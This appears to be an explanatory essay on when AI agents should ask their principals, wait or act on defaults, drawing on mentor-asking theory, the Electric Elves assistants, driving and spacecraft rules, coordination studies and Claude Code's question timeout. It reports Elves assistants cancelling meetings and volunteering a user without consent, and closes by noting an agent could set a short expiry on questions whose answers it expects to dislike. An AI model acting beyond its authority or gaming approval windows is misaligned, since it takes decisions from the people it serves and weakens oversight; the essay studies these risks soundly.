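Some errors end the task or do permanent damage, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through the whole task is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues measure regret, which is how much lower the agent's chance is than the mentor's.

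They first prove a negative result about any agent whose questions become a vanishing share of its steps. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on a long enough task, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

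The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. A standard learning method proposes an action, and the agent asks the mentor if the situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose that action. The agent also occasionally asks at random, to keep learning. As the task gets longer, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

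*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also do useful work in a world where some actions have permanent effects. The number of questions can still be large, growing with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For n = 10 and a million steps, this is about 530,000 questions, before allowing for constants.

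In both papers, the answer arrives before anything else happens, so the agent never needs a default. Plaut and colleagues mention that a mentor may not always be available and leave that case for future work. With a slow mentor, the guarantees would still make sense if the agent could wait in a safe state. Otherwise, asking adds risk. Suppose each hour of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and replies take four hours on average. Each question then adds a risk of about 0.4%, and an agent that asked 1,000 questions would have about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe while waiting.

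In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the default is instead to hand control to a trusted mentor, which the agent does when its own uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal would be risky. The paper proves that the agent's own goal-seeking won't cause an event with a simple enough description before a mentor has caused that event. The protection therefore depends on how the mentor behaves and on a mentor being available when the agent hands over control.

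An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from late help. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) considers robots that learn from an expert who takes over when the robot makes a mistake. If the expert is slow, the mistake may be anywhere in a long series of actions before the takeover, some of which were fine. The paper reports that this delay can significantly degrade what the robot learns, and proposes a method that uses when and where each takeover happened to work out what went wrong. A contract assistant that received a "no" after a day of further work would have a similar problem, and could reduce it by asking which step the principal objected to.

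### Buying time

Sometimes the best default is to move the deadline. In Scerri and colleagues' model, an agent can accept a fixed penalty to postpone, which returns it to an earlier point on the wait-cost curve. An office assistant might do this by telling everyone that a meeting will start 15 minutes late, so they don't sit in the room waiting. The agent should postpone if the expected reduction in wait costs is greater than the penalty (Lemma 2).

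If the hourly loss is constant, this kind of postponement achieves nothing, because an hour of waiting loses as much at the earlier point as at the later one. It helps when the hourly loss is rising. In the earlier version of the contract example with a rising hourly loss, asking with a five-hour timeout gained 0.86. If the assistant could return the hourly loss to its starting rate after five hours, it would be back where it began, with another 0.86 to gain. It should therefore do this whenever the reset itself would lose less than 0.86.

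Scerri and colleagues found that, when the penalty for waiting grows exponentially and the response rate is constant, the benefit is greatest if the chance of a response is moderate. If the user is unlikely to respond, the extra time will probably pass without an answer. If the user is about to respond anyway, reducing that penalty helps little because the wait is almost over.

The same pattern appears in the original contract example if the supplier offers to suspend the hourly loss for four hours. Suppose the reply rate is constant and, without the suspension, the assistant would choose the better of renewing at once and waiting for a reply. The suspension is worth 0.98 if replies take one hour on average, 2.92 if they take six hours, and 0.48 if they take two days. At a price of 1, the assistant should buy the suspension only if the average reply time is between about 1 and 22 hours.

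Any number of postponements can be optimal, depending on the wait costs, response times and decision quality (Lemma 3). Suppose the contract assistant could reset the accelerating loss repeatedly, but the resets themselves caused losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. It should be willing to make the first three resets but never the fourth, which would lose more than the 0.86 it could gain. For the office assistants, each further delay to a meeting annoyed people more than the last, and the designers ruled out a fourth. An earlier version that ignored this annoyance had delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

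Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of decision-makers. The penalty for a postponement and its length also varied, and one agent in each group could always decide instantly but less well than anyone else. In 70% of cases, the best plan transferred control more than once, for example by asking a person and later taking the decision back. Most of the best plans had fewer than eight actions. The 70% depends on the ranges the researchers drew their numbers from, so it doesn't show how often an office would need such a plan.

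Their calculations for real meetings give less support to postponing. They compared two plans in six situations. In both plans, the assistant asked the user and then decided, but in one it also postponed the meeting in between. Postponing helped in only one situation, where it raised the expected utility from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user out of the department, it lowered the utility from 14.6 to 7.7. The deployed assistants still often postponed meetings before asking. Their planning method, unlike the simpler calculation, accounted for users moving around the building, so the assistants could use the extra time to learn whether someone was on the way.

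Users could also restrict what their assistants did. Some banned moving a meeting to lunchtime, and others required the assistant to ask in certain situations. If a user's rules prohibited every action in some situation, the planning algorithm avoided any earlier action that might lead there. Similarly, if the contract assistant isn't allowed to renew the contract or let it lapse without an answer, it should ask long before the offer expires.

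### A driver who doesn't take over

A self-driving car on a motorway can wait only seconds for its driver to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the car must do if it asks the driver to take control and gets no response. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It first took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

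| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Keeps driving, shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and turns off any films or games on its own screens |
| Within 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and, if moving, adds vibration |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and turns on its hazard lights |
| At a standstill | Switches the driving system off and stays put until someone operates the car manually |

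While the car waits for the driver to take over, it may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. Ending automated control immediately would leave nobody driving, and stopping at once would endanger the traffic behind. The car's default is therefore to keep driving at first, then stop if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers must give the driver at least ten seconds to look up and take the wheel.

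If the car's system determines in advance that it can't continue beyond a motorway exit, the regulation also requires it to send the request early enough to stop before the exit without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The car must therefore send the request at least 19 seconds and 520 metres before the exit. An office agent can similarly work out when to ask by subtracting from its deadline the time its default will take and the time its principal needs to answer.

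Some situations leave no time to ask. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, because continuing to drive for ten seconds is reasonable only if the car can still drive safely.

A car that stops in its lane on a motorway is still in danger, so the regulation calls for a "minimum risk" manoeuvre, which means stopping in the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. There may be no safe place to stop. Cars that use the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

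The car also checks that the driver is available before it needs a response. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover if the driver doesn't respond to the warning within 15 seconds. Holding the wheel counts as a response only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. An office agent could similarly check that its principal is available before it starts work that might need an urgent answer, and could ask for confirmation if a "yes" arrives a second after it sends a long message.

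These rules apply to lane-keeping systems. In June, UN News (2026) reported on broader rules for automated driving, which require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to monitor how their vehicles perform on the road.

### A spacecraft that hears nothing

A distant spacecraft may go for days without a command, and a radio signal can take hours to reach it. Engineers often give it a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software is programmed to respond as if the spacecraft's equipment may have failed, and it switches to alternatives such as a backup receiver. This default is designed to restore contact instead of predicting what the controllers would have wanted.

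NASA's Voyager 2 relied on this default in April 1978. Controllers had sent it no commands for a week, so the timer ran out and the software switched to the backup receiver. That receiver turned out to be faulty and could pick up only a narrow, shifting band of frequencies. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers could not order another switch because Voyager 2 couldn't receive their commands. A week later the timer ran out again and the software selected the backup. Engineers then learned to predict which frequency it would pick up.

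The first silence occurred because the ground team hadn't sent anything, and the second because a receiver had broken. The software couldn't tell the two apart, but switching receivers was reasonable in both cases because it used few resources and the software could reverse it. The timer has to be longer than the normal gaps between commands but short enough to leave time for repairs. Similarly, a contract assistant that plans to resend its question through another channel needs to have that channel ready before the first one fails.

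### What AI developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including during work that continues without a person watching. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that stopping to wait for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It tells Claude to look for reasonable ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to ask someone, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing with useful work in the meantime. It also asks for special care with potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

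This guidance agrees with the contract calculations. If Claude had authority to sign either kind of renewal, it would have good reason to choose the cancellable one and keep working, but to wait for an answer before signing one that could lose 20. The constitution also says that Claude should not take high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, so Claude should not take such an action if it expects them to say no. If Claude notices that nobody knows a process is still running, it may close the work in an orderly way or try to get a person's attention before continuing.

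OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, relies more on a "scope of autonomy", a set of limits that the user and the model agree on in advance. These limits cover which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects, such as spending, are acceptable, and when the model must check back. Every scope must also include a time or condition for stopping. When the model reaches that point, it must stop active work, make sure any continuing effects are intended, and leave systems such as servers stable and documented. It needs a new agreement to go further.

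OpenAI's stopping time, unlike the timeouts calculated for the contract, limits how long the model may work without renewed approval, and its default is always to stop in an orderly way. That suits a research task, where stopping this way usually does little harm. It would suit the contract less well if deliveries ended when the assistant stopped, unless the user had already said what should happen to the supplier. Neither document specifies how long to wait for an answer, so the user or the agent's developer still has to choose the timeout and list the defaults the agent may act on.

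## Tasks with many steps and several open questions

An agent that can keep working while it waits loses less time, so asking can be worthwhile even when the principal is slow to reply. Suppose the contract assistant has to spend four hours checking old invoices before it can sign anything. A reply that arrives during those hours causes no delay. If the principal replies at a constant rate and takes eight hours on average, an assistant with nothing else to do should renew without asking. The busy assistant has a 39% chance of getting a reply before it finishes the invoices, so asking gains about 2.4. If no reply has arrived by then, it is in the same position as the idle assistant and should renew.

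Other work depends on the answer, and the agent can do it early only by guessing. Suppose the renewal papers take three hours to prepare and the reply takes at least that long. If the assistant prepares them while it waits, it can sign three hours sooner after a yes. After a no, it has to scrap the papers and correct the records that mention them, which subtracts 2. The expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. In general, working ahead is worthwhile if

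p × s > (1 − p) × r,

where p is the probability that the guess is right, s is the loss from delay that the early work avoids, and r is the loss from undoing it. At 70%, the assistant should work ahead unless undoing the work would lose more than 7. Work that doesn't depend on the answer should still come first, because none of it can go to waste.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to voice assistants that start work before the user has finished speaking. The developer labels each software tool according to whether it only reads information or changes something. The agent uses the reading tools at once and prepares any changes, but the software holds the changes back until the user has finished speaking and the agent has stopped revising its plan. If the user then changes the request, the agent can rewrite or cancel a step, and the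 software cancels any step that relied on a cancelled one. With large cloud models, this made the assistants 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a minor loss of accuracy.

A change the user has just requested can go ahead at the end of a sentence, but the contract assistant needs an explicit yes. In *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, an agent can look up past records while a confirmation request is open, but it must wait for approval before any action that requires consent. An expired or cancelled request does not count as approval. Work done in the meantime can be lost if the program crashes, so an agent that may wait for days should save it.

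### Searching, asking or working

Wang and colleagues put these choices into a single model, using the purchasing agents from earlier. Each agent has some independent work to finish and one missing requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Each period has four stages:

1. The agents' controller decides whether to send the manager a new question.
2. The manager turns out to be available with probability a, and if so can answer one question.
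3. Each agent searches the records, does a unit of independent work, or waits.
4. The results arrive. If an agent has found its own answer, it withdraws its question.

Each period before a task is complete carries a penalty of w, and each search a penalty of c. Notifying the manager carries a penalty of κ, and the manager's time to answer adds a penalty of η, so a question that the agent withdraws in time incurs κ but not η.

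Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

A task is blocked when the agent has finished everything except the missing requirement. If the agent has already asked and the manager is unavailable this period, another search is worthwhile when

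q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search means the manager doesn't have to answer and the task avoids an expected wait of 1/a periods. In the earlier example, w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so a success is worth 3. After four failed searches, the next has a 4.3% chance of success and an expected value of 0.13, slightly more than the penalty c. After five, the expected value is only 0.07, so the agent should wait.

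If the agent has not yet asked, a successful search also avoids the notification penalty, κ. Asking at once has an expected total loss of κ + 2.48, including any searches the agent makes while the question is pending. Searching once and asking only if the search fails has an expected total loss of 1.1 + 0.7 × (κ + 2.66), or about 2.96 + 0.7κ. The two are equal when κ is about 1.6, and below that the agent should ask at once.

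This cutoff rises to 3.06 after one failed search, 5.96 after two and 11.72 after three. The agent in the earlier example should therefore ask at once if the penalty is 1.5, but only after three failed searches if it is 8. At κ = 60, it should search six times before asking, although an agent that had already asked would stop searching after five.

### Why a busier agent should ask sooner

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, and a small example shows why. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. The table shows the expected total cost of three approaches.

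| Remaining work | Search, then ask if that fails | Ask, and search if the manager is away | Ask, with no further searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

The extra unit of work delays completion only if a search finds the answer, because otherwise the agent can do the work while it waits for the manager. A search finds the answer 50% of the time if the agent searches first and 25% of the time if it asks first, so the extra work adds an average of 0.50 units of time to the first approach and 0.25 to the second. This difference is enough to make asking first faster on average, but asking first also raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

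With one unit of work and a single useful search, the reversal happens when p is above c/η and

(w + ac)/(κ + w + aη) < p < (w + ac)/(κ + (1 − a)w + aη).

For these penalties, the range is 0.42 to 0.525. The agent should ask first below this range and search first above it, with or without the extra work.

The option to withdraw a question can increase demand on the manager, as the last column of the table shows. Some software makes an agent stop searching once it has asked. Under that rule, an agent with one unit of work should search first, at a cost of 3.60, because asking would cost 4. If it can keep searching and withdraw its question, it should ask first, at a cost of 3.55. Compared with searching first, it finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average and saves 0.05 on searches, which slightly outweighs the extra 0.50 in notifications and 0.25 in answers.

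These effects are common when an agent can search repeatedly. Under the best policy, one more unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings tested. Letting the agent withdraw questions lowered the total cost in every setting and also led to more answers in 19% to 40% of them. A developer who judges agents by how seldom they ask may therefore reward slow work. This conclusion depends on κ and η reflecting the full burden on the manager. If they are too low, the model's best policy will interrupt the manager too often.

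### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents have questions for the same manager, a simple solution is to score each question's priority based on its own task and have the manager answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues show that no such score is always best. In their counterexample, the manager is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search is enough to find out whether the records contain the answer.

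| Task | Penalty per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 instead of 6.135. With C added, the manager should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting, because B's search is likely to fail. If the manager answers B while A searches, A has a 75% chance of no longer needing an answer, in which case the manager can go straight to C.

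Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed which question the manager should answer first in 0.8%.

To coordinate larger groups, Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. A full calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, but it is feasible for one or two tasks. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i with the manager to itself, and V_ij the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the manager. The extra cost of sharing is

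Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

The policy estimates the group's total cost by adding V_i for every task and Δ_ij for every pair of tasks. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate penalties and estimated future cost. If two blocked tasks both need the manager, Δ_ij is the smaller of their penalties per period, divided by a. For example, if the penalties are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, Δ_ij is 1/0.5 = 2.

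The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are unresolved. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the lowest possible. There is no such general guarantee while searches might still succeed, but a developer can calculate a bound for a particular group of tasks. In the 815 groups checked, the median bound was 1.17 times the lowest possible cost, and the policy's actual cost was never more than 1.019 times the lowest possible.

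Comparing questions only in pairs can fail to reveal a growing queue. Suppose 12 agents each have nine units of work left, and the manager can answer one question per period. Any two questions can wait without delaying either task, so every Δ_ij is zero at first and the policy assigns the same value to answering now and answering later. If it breaks the tie by waiting, the questions pile up and the total cost is 163, when the minimum is 114. Breaking ties in favour of answering fixes this.

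The main test covered 864 groups of three or four tasks, small enough for an exact comparison with the best possible policy.

| Policy | Average excess cost | Largest excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coordination | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent plans as if it had the manager to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
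| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from each agent planning its own task well. Coordination between agents helps more as the number of tasks grows. It saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with agents that ignored each other.

The pairwise policy also needs a reasonable estimate of the manager's availability. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, its average excess cost in four-task groups rose to 0.74%, and the worst case reached 10.3%. Agents that ignored each other did slightly better here, averaging 0.53%.

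Wang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. It extracted quotes, calculated costs and searched packets of documents that included outdated and draft requirements, while the policies decided when to search, work or ask a scripted manager. The pairwise policy had its largest advantage over agents that ignored each other when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. It saved 11.2% on average, close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. The agents that ignored each other asked four questions per group and never searched, while the pairwise policy asked three questions and made 3.6 searches.

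The saving varied widely across the ten groups in that setting, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. When the manager was always available, coordination made little or no difference. The language model made no mistakes in the 640 supplier choices and always recognised whether a search had succeeded. The study therefore tests the coordination of competent agents and provides little evidence about agents that mistake a draft for the final requirement.

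The model doesn't allow for managers who check in for a while and answer several questions at once. With such a manager, agents should have their questions ready when a session starts. The model also doesn't let agents guess the missing requirement and redo the work if the guess is wrong. Agents often do this, and the value of an answer then depends on how much they have already built.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

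*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) varied when agents received missing information, using 84 task variants that each lacked some necessary details. The agents couldn't ask for these details. The software inserted them as a user message at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent typically needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the details. The study used four language models and more than 6,000 runs.

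The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which has short tasks using software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates an office; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing code. Goal information describes what to deliver, such as a spreadsheet in a certain format. Input information says where to find the data. The table gives the percentage of task-model pairs that succeeded at least once in three tries.

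| Missing information | Pairings | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 65 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
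| Input, TheAgentCompany | 50 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while input information keeps some value until about halfway. The finding about goals comes from MCP-Atlas, where 14 of 18 pairings succeeded when the agent got the information 10% of the way through, compared with 9 at 30% and 7 at 70%. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet but didn't know the user wanted a CSV file. The agents produced one if they were told early. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

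The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information given at the 90% point still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. Some of these tasks typically took only one step, so all five messages arrived at the same point and the timing couldn't matter. On TheAgentCompany, even agents with full instructions usually failed, which left little room for any effect.

The halfway point for input information is also tentative. At 30% and 50% of the way through MCP-Atlas tasks, supplying it raised success by only three points, or about one pairing in 28. Benefits were statistically significant only when the missing information was a goal or constraint, such as a date range, its absence was likely to cause failure, and it was supplied no later than 30% of the way through. In most of the results, an answer after the midpoint was no worse than none, although the paper's abstract says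 it is worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying information about goals, inputs and constraints late was always better than never supplying it.

To explain the decline, Gulati and colleagues propose that the value of an answer at time t has an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those steps, so it suits sent emails and signed contracts better than code and documents, which are often easy to revise. If the contract assistant keeps building on a guess while it waits, v in the stopping rule, the value of a reply, may shrink. If v falls from 6 to 3, the reply rate needed to justify each further hour of delay doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3.

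The amount of discarded work also grows. On TheAgentCompany, the share of pre-message steps that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. This is an upper limit on the waste, because some of these steps may have taught the agent something useful.

A second experiment shows that a capable agent can sometimes use late information well. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks to add, correct or withdraw requirements. In their test of timing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time when the update came a fifth of the way through the task and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42% over the same range. Without the update, both succeeded in about 14% of tasks or fewer. Many of the actions on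 these websites were easy to repeat with new details, and agents that recovered usually did so within about ten actions.

Gulati and colleagues also observed when agents chose to ask questions. They ran 300 sessions on seven TheAgentCompany tasks, 100 with each of three models. The instructions warned that information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it, but the agents decided when. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

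Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions come too late when the goal is missing. But while the value of goal information fell sharply early on in MCP-Atlas tasks, its timing made no reliable difference on TheAgentCompany. Asking more often didn't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to their questions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask at different times.

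A reasonable rule is to ask first about the decision that affects the most later work, and to save questions about details until the agent reaches them. The contract assistant should ask whether to renew before asking which department should pay, because the second question matters only if the contract is renewed.

### When a reply arrives late

Suppose the assistant asked at ten whether to renew at the current price, and the supplier raised the price at noon. Someone who replies yes at one o'clock is agreeing to an offer that no longer exists. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes agents for scientific work whose software prevents this kind of mix-up by giving each question an identifier based on the decision and the exact choices offered. If the choices change, the identifier changes too. If an answer is ambiguous, the software rejects it and leaves the work paused. It also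 saves the agent's work before sending the question, so the answer can't refer to something that doesn't exist yet.

When a reply matches an open question, the agent should first pause any step that might conflict with it, especially one that affects people outside the project. It can then work out which results depended on the old assumption. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model trained to make this judgement when a user sends a message partway through a task. If the message changes the objective, the model starts a new version of the task and keeps the parts that are still valid. If the user only asks about progress, the model answers briefly and continues working.

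*GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a version of the work after each successful round, including the requirements and the agent's files and memory. When the user changes something, an agent looks for an earlier version that is still compatible. The system can reuse that version as it is, return to it and change only the affected parts, or start again.

In tests with seven rounds of instructions, using the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model in one agent framework, the system answered 56% of search questions correctly, compared with 41% for restarting after every change and 34% for the framework's ordinary memory. On programming tasks, it barely beat restarting, 62% to 61%.

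Whether to repair or restart depends on how easily the agent can find everything the reply affects. Suppose the contract assistant has spent ten hours on a spending plan, and a late reply affects four hours of that work. Redoing only those four hours is quicker than starting over, but might leave an outdated figure in the plan, which would be as bad as losing 20 hours. If the chance of this is 10%, the expected loss from repairing is 4 + 2 = 6 hours, compared with 10 for restarting. If the chance is above 30%, the assistant should restart.

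An agent can acknowledge a reply and still fail to update the work that depends on it. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search box and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it corrected the box and recalculated both routes before answering. The contract assistant should likewise recalculate any total that includes the renewal, instead of just changing "renew" to "do not renew" in its summary.

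Saved versions can restore files, but they can't undo a sent email or a signature. If the assistant renews a contract under its authority to act by default and the principal says no an hour later, it should tell them at once that the contract is already in force. Cancelling for a fee may be much better than keeping the contract, but the principal was only asked about renewing and may not know about the fee. Unless the assistant already has authority to cancel, it should ask again, giving the fee and the cancellation deadline. If the contract has instead lapsed and the principal then says yes, the assistant can ask the supplier to reopen the offer, but it needs the principal's approval before accepting different terms.

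## What happened when real systems stopped waiting

In 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California began using software assistants that could answer for them. Between June and December, the assistants handled nearly 700 meetings for ten people. Scerri and colleagues built the assistants in a project called Electric Elves, and named each one Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday tracked its user's location, in some cases through a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. It could move a meeting, volunteer its user for a presentation or order lunch.

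### The Electric Elves

The first version of Friday learned from its user. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that end in a recommendation. One tree recommended an action and the other recommended whether to ask the user. Early trials were promising, but when the second tree recommended asking, Friday waited until the user answered, however long that took, while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

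The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted on its own. Performance improved, but when the assistants ran around the clock, some failed badly. One cancelled its user's meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. An assistant also put off a single meeting almost 50 times.

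The timeout was involved in only two of these failures, the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. Friday had also generalised from too few examples before it volunteered its user for the presentation, as it had when it cancelled the meeting with the director. The assistant that kept postponing was correctly following a rule that didn't account for the annoyance of repeated delays.

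A longer timeout would not have fixed the rules. If the contract assistant's 70% estimate came from a bad rule and the true probability was 50%, renewing after a timeout would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, while letting the contract lapse would be worth 0. The timeout determines how often the assistant acts on its default, but someone has to check separately whether the default is good.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees and the fixed timeout with the planning method whose equations appear earlier. A Friday could now choose a short postponement over a risky guess, or one longer delay over many short ones.

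Over several months, the planning method made many thousands of decisions about whether to ask or act. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, even though users were unpredictable and the assistants often couldn't tell where users were. When a user didn't respond, the assistant often transferred the decision several times.

There were few users, and two of those whose assistants failed, Milind Tambe and David Pynadath, co-wrote the paper, so the designers were partly judging their own system on their own meetings. They also ran the timeout first and the planning method later. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from other changes, such as users learning what their assistants could do. One wrongly cancelled meeting is enough to show that a fixed timeout can force a bad decision. But the researchers chose the four failures because they were dramatic,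 so dividing four by 700 would not give a failure rate.

### Claude Code's 60 seconds

In 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also went from waiting indefinitely to acting after a short timeout. Its AskUserQuestion tool, which asks users multiple-choice questions, began continuing without an answer around the start of July. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent listing of software releases, dates that version to 1 July and mentions new internal controls for detecting that a user is away from the keyboard. Version 2.1.198 is therefore the most likely starting point, though Anthropic's own changelog omits the change.

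The 60-second figure comes from users, including the programmer who wrote *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*. The programmer thought the first occurrence was a glitch and started investigating after the third.

Anthropic reversed the default within days. According to its notes for version 2.1.200, Claude Code now waits for an answer to its questions unless the user turns on a timeout. Classmethod, a company that resells Claude, described the change on 4 July in *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). The programmer's complaint is dated 9 July, so the programmer was probably still running an older version.

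Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the question tool, explained the change on Hacker News. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timeout liked it. Thariq apologised and said that the timeout should have been optional from the start and listed in the changelog. Thariq had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but had realised that some users were treating it as one.

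One commenter confirmed the original problem, having left Claude to work for hours and returned to find that it had asked a question early on and stopped. Waiting indefinitely was the wrong default for this user, but a minute was too short for the programmer at the keyboard, so a single timeout can't suit both. We also can't infer much from either user's needs about what Claude is permitted to do without an answer.

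Users can now opt in to a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, notes that the option works only in a user's personal settings. A shared project therefore can't impose a timeout on everyone who works on it.

When the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected. Classmethod points out that this may not be the one Claude marked as recommended, and that the tool returns no selection if the user has chosen nothing. If a principal moved the cursor to "let the contract lapse" while thinking and then took a phone call, the software could accept that as their answer, regardless of the assistant's 70% estimate.

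Anthropic has continued to restrict automatic answers. Some programs run Claude Code without its usual interface. According to the 9 November changelog, Claude Code now rejects such a program's answer to a question if the program sets an undocumented field called afkTimeoutMs. The name suggests a timeout in milliseconds for a user who is away from the keyboard.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, traces it to an optional field in the request for user input. If the field is present, the surrounding program may resolve the question without a reply after the stated interval. Mercer suggests telling Codex to omit the field, or using a small script to remove it before the question reaches the program. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion said that OpenAI had refused to let users turn the timer off, but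 the only evidence for this is the comment itself.

Mercer's first remedy works only if the model can decide whether its own question expires. An agent with that choice could set a short window when it expects an inconvenient answer. OpenClaw, another agent program, guards against this for some delegated tasks. It gives a person ten minutes to approve them, and the model cannot override the overall time limit in its request.

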